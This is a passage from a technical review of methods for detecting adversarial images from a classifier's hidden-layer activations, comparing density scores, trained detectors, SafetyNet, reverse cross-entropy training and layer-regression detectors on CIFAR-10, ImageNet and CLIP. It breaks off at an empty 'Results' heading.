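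K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the images xᵢ in Xₜ. A training image with nearly identical activations adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution fades. If σ is too small, the density has gaps between training images; if it is too large, the density blurs real differences. A low score marks the image as unusual for its predicted class.

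The group expected this to work when an image had left its own class without getting close to the wrong one. For images that did get close, they also measured the classifier's uncertainty by running it 50 times with random units switched off and recording how much its output varied.

On CIFAR-10, the density score usually fell after an attack. The drop was most reliable when the attack continued well past the boundary:

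| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Density lower than the original's | Uncertainty higher than the original's |
|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued past the boundary | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| CW | 92.4% | 92.9% |

Continued BIM made the classifier's output more stable than before in nearly every case, but the classifier's activations were far from those of the clean training images. A detector based on uncertainty alone would therefore have missed the attack that density estimation caught best.

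*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, however, found that adversarial images often had a higher density than the originals. Its experiments used the CW attack to find the closest adversarial image to each CIFAR-10 test image. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had the higher density, so it was more typical of its wrong class than the original was of the right one. Detection by density did work on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

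The two CIFAR-10 results come from different classifiers and different versions of CW. Feinman and colleagues used a version that alters few pixels but can alter them a lot, with an average L2 change of 2.70. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports an average of 0.169 elsewhere, for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The size of the change may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because BIM stopped at the boundary averaged only 0.48 and still lowered the density in most cases. The second result at least shows that adversarial activations are not always unusual.

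### How a trained detector can succeed where an anomaly score fails

The density score compares the original image with one class and the attacked image with another. The original may be an odd-looking cat, far from most other cats, while the attack moves it into a crowded group of dogs. The score also treats all directions alike, so it doesn't account for how little clean images vary in some of them.

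In the two-dimensional example, suppose an attack moves an unusual cat from (−4.5, 0) to (3, 0.6). With σ = 1 and many training images, the original image's density is about 47% of the maximum for cats, and the adversarial image's density is about 72% of the maximum for dogs. Density estimation therefore rates the adversarial image as more typical than the original. But the adversarial image is three standard deviations above the dogs' vertical average, and the threshold of 0.5 detects it.

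The Mahalanobis distance avoids this mistake because it scales each direction by its variation. But any score that adds up deviations in every direction can still miss a shift in one. Suppose a layer has 512 independent, normally distributed activations, and an attack always shifts the same one upwards by three standard deviations. The sum of the squared scaled deviations averages 512 on clean images, with a standard deviation of about 32. The attack raises this sum by only 9 on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. A detector that has learned which activation to check would have an AUROC of about 0.98.

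A trained detector can also learn whether attacks raise or lower a measurement. Kernel density estimation assumes that adversarial images have low density. If attacks on some classifier tend to raise the density instead, a trained detector can use that increase, provided that it differs from the ordinary variation among clean images.

A linear detector can learn to recognize an attack only if the attack changes the activations in a consistent way. If the attack shifted a different activation at random each time, up or down, the detector would learn nothing useful, though the anomaly score would still do at least slightly better than chance. Metzen and colleagues discuss evidence for and against this consistency. Other researchers had found single perturbations that fool a network on a large share of images, which suggests some regularity. However, many such perturbations exist and they can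 have little in common, so attacks could in principle vary irregularly among them. The detector's success suggests that the attacks it was tested on were more regular than that.

### What happens to recognisable features?

Linear probes show more concretely what an attack changes. A probe is a simple model, such as logistic regression, that predicts whether an image has a certain property from the activations of one layer. In a small exploratory experiment, researchers built classifiers for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. They then trained a separate probe at each layer for concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid", and attacked the images with repeated FGSM steps.

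As the attack changed the classifier's prediction from lemon to tomato, the "ovaloid" concept faded from the last layer and "sphere" appeared. The "sphere" probes in the first layer and a middle layer showed no such change, which hints that the attack's trace varies between layers. When the attack changed the prediction from lemon to banana, "yellow" stayed the same in all the layers examined, presumably because both fruits are yellow.

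In these examples, the attack replaced only the features that distinguish the two classes. This makes detection from the last layer harder, because roundness is normal in an image labelled "tomato". The detector would have to pick up some other side effect of the attack or an unusual combination of features. The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of a few illustrated examples and the researchers were not sure that their probes measured the intended concepts.

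### Which attacks should leave a trace?

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compared how four attacks with a very small perturbation budget of 1/255 affected activations in the penultimate layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured how much the spread of activations differed between a batch of 50 adversarial images and a batch of 50 clean ones, and how often a statistical test based on this difference flagged the adversarial batch. They set the test to raise false alarms on 5% of clean batches.

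| Attack | Change in spread | Batches flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.140 | 79% |
| PGD | 0.080 | 65% |
| CW | 0.070 | 51% |
| AutoAttack | 0.046 | 26% |

FGSM, the crudest attack, left the clearest trace, and AutoAttack left the faintest. A test on 50 images can detect a difference far too weak to identify any one of them as adversarial, so these figures are better evidence of how the attacks rank than of how detectable a single image is.

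The attacker's target also matters. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP's embedding, the vector that its image encoder outputs. The attacked embeddings moved in directions that are rare among clean ones, much as boundary tilting would predict. Kernel density estimation, which had failed on CIFAR-10 in 2017, reached an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.987 on ImageNet. But this displacement is to be expected, because the attacks targeted the embedding itself.

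The same researchers also tested ALBEF, a model that encodes the image and the text separately and then fuses them. When they attacked the image embedding, density estimation on that embedding detected the attacks with an AUROC of 0.968 on ImageNet. When they attacked the fused representation instead, the AUROC fell to 0.668. The image embedding was no longer the attack's target, and it held much less trace of the perturbation.

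An attacker is most likely to leave a trace in an ordinary classifier's penultimate layer by taking one large step, or by continuing to perturb the image long after the label has changed, without trying to keep the other activations normal. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary should be harder to detect, because it needs smaller pixel changes, which will tend to have smaller side effects, and because some ambiguous clean images also lie near the boundary.

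An attack may leave no trace in a hidden layer if it makes the activations typical of the wrong class. An attacker with access to the classifier could try to do this by adjusting a picture of a cat until its activations match those of a real photograph of a dog. The closer the match, the harder it would be for any detector on that layer to tell the two images apart, however much training data it had.

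## How well do detectors that read only the penultimate layer work?

Detectors on the penultimate layer do well against attackers who don't know about them, with published AUROCs often above 0.95. In some tests, though, a much simpler check on the classifier's confidence does almost as well. Gorbett and Blanchard's 2020 experiments allow a direct comparison on three datasets.

### A linear detector on three classifiers

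Gorbett and Blanchard trained linear SVMs on the penultimate-layer activations of three pretrained classifiers. Two were ResNet-50s with 2,048 activations each, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The third, for Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64-pixel images in 200 classes), was a WideResNet with 128 activations. The SVMs also received the classifier's softmax probabilities, sorted by size, which gave the CIFAR-10 detector 2,058 inputs.

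The class probabilities contain no information beyond the penultimate activations, because the final layer computes them from those activations. Sorting the probabilities still helps a linear detector, because it puts the highest one in the same position whatever the image's class, which a weighted sum of activations can't do.

The attacks were FGSM with a budget of 0.01, PGD, and the L2 and L∞ versions of CW. The L2 version of CW used a margin of zero, so it stopped just past the class boundary. For CW and PGD, Gorbett and Blanchard used the default settings of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its default PGD budget of 0.3 is large, although the effect on the pixels depends on how the images are scaled. Gorbett and Blanchard looked at the first 20 images from each attack to check that they still seemed realistic.

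Each test used equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified images. In five-fold cross-validation, the SVM trained on four fifths of the data and was scored on the rest, until each fifth had been the test set once. Most sets had between 3,500 and 50,000 images. The smallest was for ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, because the classifier made only 475 mistakes.

The table gives the SVM's AUROC, followed by the AUROC from using the highest softmax probability alone.

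| Images to detect | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.980 / 0.830 | 0.999 / 0.998 | 1.0 / 0.949 |
| CW, L2 | 0.991 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 0.908 | 0.930 / 0.890 |
| CW, L∞ | 1.0 / 0.916 | 0.887 / 0.855 | 0.875 / 0.870 |
| PGD | 1.0 / 0.999 | 1.0 / 0.990 | 0.996 / 0.990 |
| All kinds of error together | 0.969 / 0.925 | 0.931 / 0.886 | 0.941 / 0.881 |

(The paper's ImageNet table seems to have two of the SVM's column headings swapped. The figures here follow the reading that matches the joint AUROC of 0.941 in the abstract. On the other reading, the SVM's AUROC would be 0.847 for the L∞ version of CW and 0.911 for the L2 version.)

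The activations helped most with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They helped much less with CW on ImageNet, and not at all when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the CW images. At that threshold, the SVM also flagged 44.4% of correctly classified images for L∞ CW, while the confidence check flagged 32.0%. For L2 CW, the rates were 23.6% and 22.3%.

CW with a zero margin leaves the top two classes almost tied, so low confidence is a good sign of this attack. PGD images instead had an average top probability of nearly 100%, compared with 80% for correctly classified images from ImageNet and 86% for those from Tiny ImageNet. A check on confidence alone therefore has to flag low confidence to catch CW and high confidence to catch PGD. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose between these in advance, so the scores for confidence alone somewhat overstate how well it would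 work.

### One detector for every kind of error

Gorbett and Blanchard mainly wanted a single detector for every kind of classifier failure, including corrupted images (blurred or noisy, for example), images from unfamiliar classes and ordinary mistakes. On this joint task, they report AUROCs of 0.973 for CIFAR-10, 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 for ImageNet.

The two higher figures come from classifiers that other researchers had trained with Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class equal probability when shown unrelated images. With ordinary pretrained classifiers, the joint AUROCs were 0.969 and 0.931. The ImageNet figure is for an ordinary classifier. Outlier Exposure also made CW harder to detect on CIFAR-10, where the SVM's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.891 for the L2 version and from 1.0 to 0.910 for the L∞ version. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised both scores above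 0.99.

To catch 95% of all errors on ImageNet, the joint detector had to flag 27.7% of the images that the classifier got right, compared with 47.2% for confidence alone. That is still too many for most systems. The joint detector also failed on PGD images because the classifier's confidence on them was unusually high, and Gorbett and Blanchard advise training a separate detector for them.

Ordinary mistakes were among the hardest errors to detect, with AUROCs of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.847 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.898 on ImageNet. Corrupted images were easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.982 on all three datasets.

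### Signs of tampering or signs of error?

Because Gorbett and Blanchard left out failed attacks, the classifier had misclassified every image that the SVM was trained to flag. The SVM could therefore have learned to recognise signs of error, such as two classes with similar scores, rather than signs of tampering. That would be fine for the use that Gorbett and Blanchard describe, a self-driving car that alerts the driver when its vision system is probably wrong, but not for a security team looking for attacks.

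The SVM clearly uses more than low confidence. In one test, Gorbett and Blanchard kept only CIFAR-10 images with a top probability above 0.99999 and excluded PGD attacks. On these images, the confidence check had an AUROC of 0.513, close to guessing, while the SVM reached 0.922.

The SVM also seems to have learned something specific to FGSM, rather than only a general sign of error. Its AUROC on FGSM images was 0.999 when Gorbett and Blanchard included FGSM in the training set, but 0.822 when they trained it only on the other kinds of error.

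Another test used SVMs trained to tell one kind of error from another. The AUROC was 1.0 for FGSM images against ordinary mistakes. It was also 1.0 for ordinary CIFAR-10 mistakes against images from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset drawn from the same collection of small photographs. Perfect separation of two such similar sets is surprising, and a difference in how the experimenters prepared the sets could have contributed to both results. The FGSM result therefore may not be strong evidence that attacks affect the layer in a distinctive way.

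The most direct way to check whether the SVM can tell disturbances that cause errors from harmless ones would be to test it on attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Gorbett and Blanchard ran this test on corrupted images but not on attacked ones. The SVM distinguished the corrupted images that the classifier labeled correctly from those it mislabeled with an AUROC of 0.956.

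Gorbett and Blanchard explain their results by the "blessing of dimensionality", the fact that a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of points if there are enough dimensions. This explains a good fit to the training data better than a good test score. The SVM for ordinary CIFAR-10 mistakes trained on about 760 images with 2,058 inputs each. Even if the labels were random, some flat boundary would almost certainly separate the two groups, because there are more inputs than images, but it would do no better than chance on new images. The high test scores therefore mean that the activations of correctly and incorrectly classified images differ in some regular way, which a large number of dimensions doesn't explain by itself.

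The paper also warns that attacks on the penultimate features will probably defeat the detector. It gives the example of LOTS, an algorithm that alters an image until its features mimic those of another image. Other researchers designed LOTS to defeat OpenMax, an earlier method that also looks for unusual penultimate activations. None of the four attacks in the experiments targeted the penultimate features.

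### SafetyNet turns activations into codes

Three years earlier, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth had designed *SafetyNet* to make this kind of evasion difficult. They assumed that an attack switches on an unusual combination of units late in the network, and that the combination matters more than the exact activations. Their RBF-kernel SVM therefore reads codes that record only where each activation lies relative to one or three thresholds.

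Lu and colleagues attached the detector to the 4,096-unit last hidden layer of VGG19 for ImageNet, and to a late layer of a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and both versions of BIM. When they trained and tested on the same attack, the detector was about as accurate as Metzen's convolutional one, even though the codes discard most of the detail in the activations. It did better than Metzen's when they trained it on an L∞ attack and tested it on the others. Lu and colleagues think the coarse codes helped by hiding small, irrelevant differences between attacks.

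DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect on ImageNet. It can pick whichever of the 999 wrong classes is closest, so it seldom needs to change the activations much. When Lu and colleagues required it to push the correct class out of the classifier's top five predictions, the changes had to be larger, and the detector caught far more of the adversarial images.

They also built an application, SceneProof, in which a VGG19 classifier checks whether a photograph shows a real scene by comparing it with a depth map from a 3D camera. The attacker takes a fake pair of photograph and depth map and alters the depth map so that the classifier accepts the pair as real. The detector on the last hidden layer flagged 88.6% of the attacked fake pairs. Among pairs that had not been attacked, it flagged 17.1% of the fake ones and 11.6% of the real ones, so it would have rejected about one in nine genuine photographs.

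### Why SafetyNet should be hard to attack

A gradient attack uses the detector's gradient to find small pixel changes that lower its score. Codes make such changes hard to find, because a small change usually moves no activation across its threshold and so leaves the code unchanged. The RBF kernel makes them even harder to find. If σ is 2 (an illustrative value), a stored code that differs from the new one in 10 positions has a weight of exp(−10/8), or about 0.29, and one that differs in 100 positions has a weight of about 0.000004. An image whose code is far from all the stored ones therefore gets almost the same score whichever way it moves, so the gradient is too small to guide the attack.

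Lu and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker with access to it. They replaced the sharp thresholds with smooth curves and increased σ to give the attack usable gradients, then ran it on a sample of 3,200 image pairs. Without any attack, 9.7% of fake pairs passed both the classifier and the detector. An attack on the classifier alone raised this only to 9.9%, and the detector-aware attack raised it to 16.3%. Against Metzen's detector, the detector-aware attack got 26.3% of fake pairs through.

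This test is limited because the attack used a smoothed copy of the detector, which may have matched the real one poorly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that a defence can look robust merely because the attack can't optimise through it, a problem known as gradient masking. A better copy or a search method without gradients might have made the attack more effective.

Lu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that an attacker who picks a code the detector accepts faces an intractable search for an image that produces it. Their reason is that the images that produce a given code can form disconnected regions in pixel space. But a search that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in practice. Training a neural network is also a search with no guarantee of success, and simple gradient methods usually succeed at it.

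### Training the classifier to expose attacks

All of these detectors use the classifier's activations as they are. Some researchers have instead trained the classifier so that attacks stand out more in its last hidden layer. This loses one advantage of a separate detector, that a system's owner can add it without changing the classifier.

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, changed the classifier's training loss. Ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p_y, rewards a high probability for the correct class y and ignores how the rest is divided. A classifier for ten classes can label a cat correctly while giving "dog" a far higher probability than "lorry". Reverse cross-entropy depends only on the wrong classes. For L classes, it is

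RCE = −(1/(L − 1)) Σ_{i≠y} ln pᵢ

The loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0 and the wrong classes all have the same probability, which is 1/9 when there are ten classes. A classifier trained this way gives the correct class the lowest probability, so Pang and colleagues reverse the sign of every logit before the final softmax. The correct class then gets the highest probability, and the wrong classes remain nearly tied.

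If every output of the reversed classifier is within α of its target, then after the sign change the probabilities of any two wrong classes provably differ by at most 2α²(L − 1)², where L is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.001, that is about 0.00016. The distance from a perfect answer can be much larger, up to α(L − 1)², or 0.081 in the same example.

The tie between wrong classes makes attacks easier to detect for the same reason as the vertical axis did in the earlier two-dimensional example. For clean CIFAR-10 images, the nine wrong classes have nearly equal logits, so eight of the nine independent differences between logits are close to zero. An attack that raises the logit of one wrong class breaks this tie before the image reaches the decision boundary. To look normal on the other side, the image must then have nearly equal logits for the nine classes other than the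 newly predicted one.

Pang and colleagues used kernel density estimation on the penultimate activations as their detector. That is an anomaly score, so their results measure how far attacks stand out in the layer rather than how well a trained detector would do. On CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet, the AUROCs were:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.980 |
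| BIM | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 0.842 | 0.939 |
| JSMA, which changes few pixels | 0.858 | 0.954 |
| CW | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| CW with a large margin | 0.754 | 0.918 |

The new loss helped most where ordinary training had done worst, and it barely changed accuracy on clean images. A 32-layer ResNet mislabelled 7.02% of clean test images with the new loss and 7.13% with ordinary training. A 56-layer version mislabelled 6.60% with the new loss and 6.49% with ordinary training.

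To test the broken-tie explanation, Pang and colleagues also scored images by how evenly the classifier divided probability among the classes it had not chosen. For ordinary CW, the new loss raised this score's AUROC from 0.502 to 0.947, which fits the explanation. For CW with a large margin, the AUROC rose only to 0.536, while density estimation reached 0.918, so those images must also have been unusual in some other way.

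Pang and colleagues then ran a detector-aware version of CW, which reverse cross-entropy made harder but did not prevent. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average change (root mean square) of 3.89 brightness steps per pixel value against the new classifier and 1.26 against the ordinary one. They describe the noise as plainly visible, but it is not large by the usual standards, since an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by 8 steps. 88% of the attacked images still reached the attack's target density, which was the median for the training set.

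### Giving adversarial images their own cluster

Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, used adversarial images when training the classifier. They had found that adversarial images form clusters in the last layer, and that these clusters overlap with clean images of the wrong class. A detector that reads only that layer cannot separate images whose representations overlap completely. However, the attack in their main demonstration, on handwritten digits, was designed to move each image towards the centre of the wrong class, so some overlap was bound to appear.

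Their network assigns every class a fixed centre in the space of last-layer outputs and gives an image the label of the nearest one. If the image is too far from that centre, the detector flags it. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of clean images. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Attack the current network with PGD, moving each image towards the nearest wrong centre.
2. If the altered image gets within the threshold of that centre, train the network to move it to a separate centre for adversarial images. If it doesn't, train the network to return it to its original class.

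On CIFAR-10, Joe and colleagues tested this defence against a detector-aware PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. The attack succeeded on 40% of images, compared with 55% when they left out the adversarial centre and trained the network to assign every altered image to its original class, so the separate cluster helped. Against an undefended classifier that rejected images with low confidence, the attack always succeeded.

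The new network was much less accurate than the undefended one on clean CIFAR-10 images, labelling 84% correctly compared with 98%. On clean MNIST images, the figures were 97% and 99%.

The clusters' advantage over ordinary adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to label attacked images correctly, is also doubtful. TRADES, one such method, had a clean accuracy of 83%. When Joe and colleagues used its confidence as a detector, the same attack succeeded on 40% of images, as it did against their own network. The clusters did better at a budget of 0.06, where the attack succeeded on 61% of images, against 82% for TRADES. But TRADES had the higher AUROC at both budgets, so which method ranks higher depends on the threshold.

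Tighter clusters can also make images from unfamiliar classes harder to detect, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found with a training loss that pulls each class's features together. The paper didn't study attacks, but a classifier in use has to handle unfamiliar images too.

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) uses auxiliary networks to refine features from a classifier's intermediate layers so that they form tighter clusters. An existing detector based on RBF-kernel SVMs had a higher average F1 with these features. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real.

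### Tests from 2026

Most of the detailed results for trained detectors on the penultimate layer date from 2017 to 2020. Those studies used ResNet and VGG classifiers and did not test AutoAttack, which some of them predate. More recent papers use the layer mainly to test anomaly scores or to provide a baseline for newer detectors.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* tested six anomaly detectors on the activations of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier design, trained on CIFAR-10. Using only the penultimate layer, the best detector for each attack gave an average AUROC of 0.918. Five of the six detectors did better with that layer alone than with all the hidden layers joined together. Picking the best detector after seeing the results makes 0.918 a little optimistic. But these detectors were trained without adversarial images, so a detector trained on examples of an attack might do better at detecting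 that attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a logistic detector on the classifier's activations as one of their baselines and attacked it directly. Under these L∞ attacks, it did substantially worse than their much larger verifier, which had an AUROC of about 0.79 on CIFAR-10.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to CLIP-style models. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a small detector on how strongly an image matches a set of text prompts. These scores come from the model's final image embedding, much as a classifier's logits come from its penultimate layer. In one set of tests on CW images, detectors trained on CW had an AUROC between 0.975 and 0.997, depending on the model, while those trained on PGD had an AUROC between 0.921 and 0.971.

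*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) passes the image through CLIP instead of using the attacked classifier's activations. It checks CLIP's embedding for signs of the perturbation, since the embedding is sensitive to small changes in pixels as well as to the subject of the picture. A defender could therefore use it to protect a classifier whose hidden layers are inaccessible, such as one available only as an online service.

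## Do other layers reveal more than the penultimate one?

A detector on the penultimate layer doesn't use the activations of earlier layers. Metzen and colleagues found that the best layer for their detector depended on the attack, so the last hidden layer isn't always the right choice. Because an attack changes the image only slightly, the early layers may still hold evidence of the original class that the penultimate layer has lost, though giving a detector more activations can also make it worse.

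### Three sets of features from one network

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* compares three descriptions of the same images, all taken from an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first is the penultimate layer's activations, and the second is the activations of all the hidden layers joined into one vector. The third, the "knowledge matrix", has a row for each class that splits the class's logit into one contribution from each input value and one from the network's constants. In a ReLU network, an input value's contribution is the value times the logit's gradient with respect to it. A 2024 paper had proposed basing a detector on this matrix.

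The table gives the average AUROC of six anomaly detectors over 16 attacks.

| Detector | Penultimate layer | Knowledge matrix | All hidden layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.917 | 0.638 | 0.208 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.289 |
| Distance to nearest clean images | 0.904 | 0.798 | 0.165 |
| Isolation forest | 0.853 | 0.518 | 0.175 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 0.847 | 0.374 | 0.176 |
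| One-class SVM | 0.512 | 0.550 | 0.356 |

Five of the six detectors did best on the penultimate layer. The exception was the one-class SVM, which performed close to chance on both the penultimate layer and the knowledge matrix. All six did better on the penultimate layer than on all the layers combined.

The all-layer AUROCs are oddly far below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.165 means that the detector usually scored a clean image as more unusual than an adversarial one. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.835, so the joined activations carried information about the attacks. Clean images alone can't show that the score should be reversed, whereas a detector trained on labelled clean and adversarial images would learn this from the labels.

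If the early layers had only obscured the useful activations, the scores would have moved towards 0.5 and stopped there. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, suggest one possible explanation. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to a late layer of a VGG classifier. Along the first 500 to 700 directions, adversarial images lay closer to the centre than clean images did. An anomaly score that depended mostly on such directions would rate adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. Nobody has tested whether this happened in AlexNet.

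A multi-layer baseline beat every entry in the table, with an average AUROC of 0.937. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and combines the distances with logistic regression. But the logistic regression was trained on labelled examples of each attack, while the six detectors in the table were trained without any. The gain of 0.02 over the best single-layer detector could therefore come from the extra layers, the labels or both.

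Another test compressed the features before computing the Mahalanobis distance. With only 16 directions kept, the penultimate layer scored 0.925 and the knowledge matrix 0.817. Keeping more directions from the same images steadily lowered the knowledge matrix's score to 0.590.

One small network on one dataset can't show how the layers compare in a ResNet or a transformer. The experiment does show that a detector with access to more layers can do worse than one with fewer. The numbers come from finished tables, and the files with the individual results no longer exist, so nobody can check whether an error caused the strange all-layer scores.

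### Predicting the last features from earlier ones

In the two-dimensional example above, no detector on the penultimate layer could tell an attacked cat at (3, 0) from the average clean dog. A detector that also reads an earlier layer might tell them apart if the attacked image's activations there still look like a cat's.

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, built a detector on this mismatch, called layer regression. An attack has to keep the pixels almost unchanged while changing the output a lot, so they expected it to affect late layers more than early ones. The detector works in four steps:

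1. Take part of the activations from three earlier layers and join them into one vector, v(x).
2. Train a small network m, with two hidden layers, to predict the penultimate activations h(x) from v(x), using clean images only.
3. For a new image, compare the prediction with the actual penultimate activations.
4. Flag the image if the error is too large.

With D penultimate activations, the score is the mean squared error:

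s(x) = (1/D) ‖m(v(x)) − h(x)‖²

Suppose the network predicts each activation in the two-dimensional example with a typical error of 1. Clean images then score about 1 on average. For the attacked cat, the network predicts activations near (−3, 0) from the early layers, but the actual activations are (3, 0). The score is about 6²/2, or 18, even though (3, 0) is an ordinary position for a dog.

For ResNet-50, Mumcu and Yilmaz used slices of three convolutional layers, which gave the small network 8,330 inputs and 2,048 values to predict. They trained it on 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and tested it on the other 10,000, leaving out those the classifier got wrong.

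They ran seven attacks, including BIM and PGD, on six classifiers, three convolutional and three transformer-based. The average AUROC was 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. The lowest ImageNet result was 0.92, for InceptionV3 under the ANDA attack. Results varied more on CIFAR-100, falling to 0.85 for ANDA on a vision transformer and 0.87 for PGD on DeiT, another transformer.

Layer regression took 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop with an Nvidia 4090 graphics card. EPS-AD, a detector based on a diffusion model (a type of image generator), had a similar AUROC on a smaller ImageNet test but took about 3 seconds. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe layer regression as 1.3 million times faster, but by their own timings it is about 7,500 times faster. Even so, only layer regression could run on live video.

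#### Does the relation between layers do the work?

A small network given only a few early activations can't recognise 1,000 kinds of object as well as ResNet-50 can, so its predictions of the penultimate activations must be fairly crude. If it only predicted the average activations of all clean images, the score would only measure how far an image's activations are from that average. Layer regression would then be an ordinary anomaly score on the penultimate layer, and the early layers would contribute nothing.

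Such a score could still detect many of these attacks. All seven keep raising the classifier's error after the label changes, which tends to move the penultimate activations a long way. A useful control would replace the small network's prediction with the clean average and measure how much the AUROC falls.

A test on DeiT and CIFAR-100 gives some evidence that the early layers do matter. Mumcu and Yilmaz changed which of the classifier's attention layers supplied the inputs and left the target alone:

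| Layers used for the prediction | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The inputs make a difference, since all four rows would otherwise be about the same. The pattern also fits Mumcu and Yilmaz's explanation. The attack barely changes the first layer, but that layer is too far from the penultimate layer to predict it well. The last attention layer predicts the penultimate layer easily, but the attack has already altered both, so the prediction still matches.

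The same table shows how much the choice of layers matters. Training needs no adversarial images, but Mumcu and Yilmaz chose the layers after comparing results on attacks. Their main results for DeiT on CIFAR-100 use the layers in the best row of this table, and the PGD and PIF scores are the same in both places. A defender with no adversarial images could easily choose a worse set. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest picking three layers at random from the middle three fifths of the network, but that rule would allow the third row as well as the second.

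#### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The argument for layer regression assumes that an attack maximises the classifier's error within its budget. DeepFool and zero-margin CW instead look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and neither is among the seven attacks. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested AutoAttack and got AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. One of AutoAttack's four parts, FAB, looks for the smallest change too, but AutoAttack normally runs its parts in turn, each only on the images the earlier parts failed on. The first part, a version of PGD called APGD, fools an undefended classifier on almost every image, so FAB contributes little to the score.

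Results can differ when AutoAttack's four attacks are tested separately. Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, measured how much of an image's activation lies in directions that a layer's weights emphasize little. This score helped to detect APGD in Wide ResNets, but FAB and Square Attack were harder to detect because their scores overlapped more with those of clean images. This detector differs from layer regression, but the result is a good reason not to treat a detector's high score on AutoAttack as evidence about all four attacks.

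### Reconstructing earlier layers from the last one

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from a more specific assumption about how an attack grows. They expect the change in activations to stay about the same size from most layers to the next, but to jump at a few. If zₖ(x) is the output of layer k, with Dₖ activations, a jump between layers k and k + 1 means that

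‖zₖ₊₁(x′) − zₖ₊₁(x)‖² / Dₖ₊₁ ≫ ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

A detector can't measure this directly, because it has the altered image x′ but not the original x. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks, Rₖ, each of which reconstructs the activations of one earlier layer from those of the last hidden layer, z_L. As in layer regression, they train only on clean images. If an attack gives an image of a cat dog-like final activations, the reconstructions should also be dog-like, and they won't match the earlier layers where the activations still resemble a cat's.

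The reconstruction error at layer k is

eₖ = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

The recovery score then combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they are spread over n layers:

RT(x) = [ln n − H(softmax(e))] × ln(mean of eₖ)

H is the entropy, which is highest when the errors are equal. With four layers and an error of 1 at each, the score is 0. If one error rises to 6, the part in brackets becomes 1.27, the mean error becomes 2.25, and the score is about 1.03.

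If the mean error is below 1, its logarithm in the formula is negative, and concentrating the error in one layer lowers the score. Whether a jump raises or lowers the score can therefore depend on the scale of the activations.

#### A separate test for the output

No later layer exists from which to reconstruct the logits, so Yun and colleagues added a second test for attacks that mainly affect the output. They learn up to six mild image transformations that barely change the classifier's predictions on clean images but do disturb its hidden layers. For each transformation g, the test measures two things:

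- Δz is the average squared change in the hidden activations.
- Δℓ is the squared distance between the new class probabilities and a fully confident vote for the original label.

The logit score is the average over the transformations of

ln(H(p) × Δℓ) − ln Δz

where p is the vector of class probabilities for the untransformed image. The score is high when the classifier is unsure of an image and a small disturbance inside the network has a large effect on its answer. This should suit attacks that stop near a class boundary.

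To combine the tests, Yun and colleagues convert each score to its percentile among clean images, then to the matching value on a standard normal curve. The final score is the sum of the squares of these two values. A clean image scores 2 on average, while an image at the 99.9th percentile on one test gets 9.5 from that test alone. Because the values are squared, the detector also flags unusually low scores, which makes the sign problem in the recovery score less serious.

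#### Results

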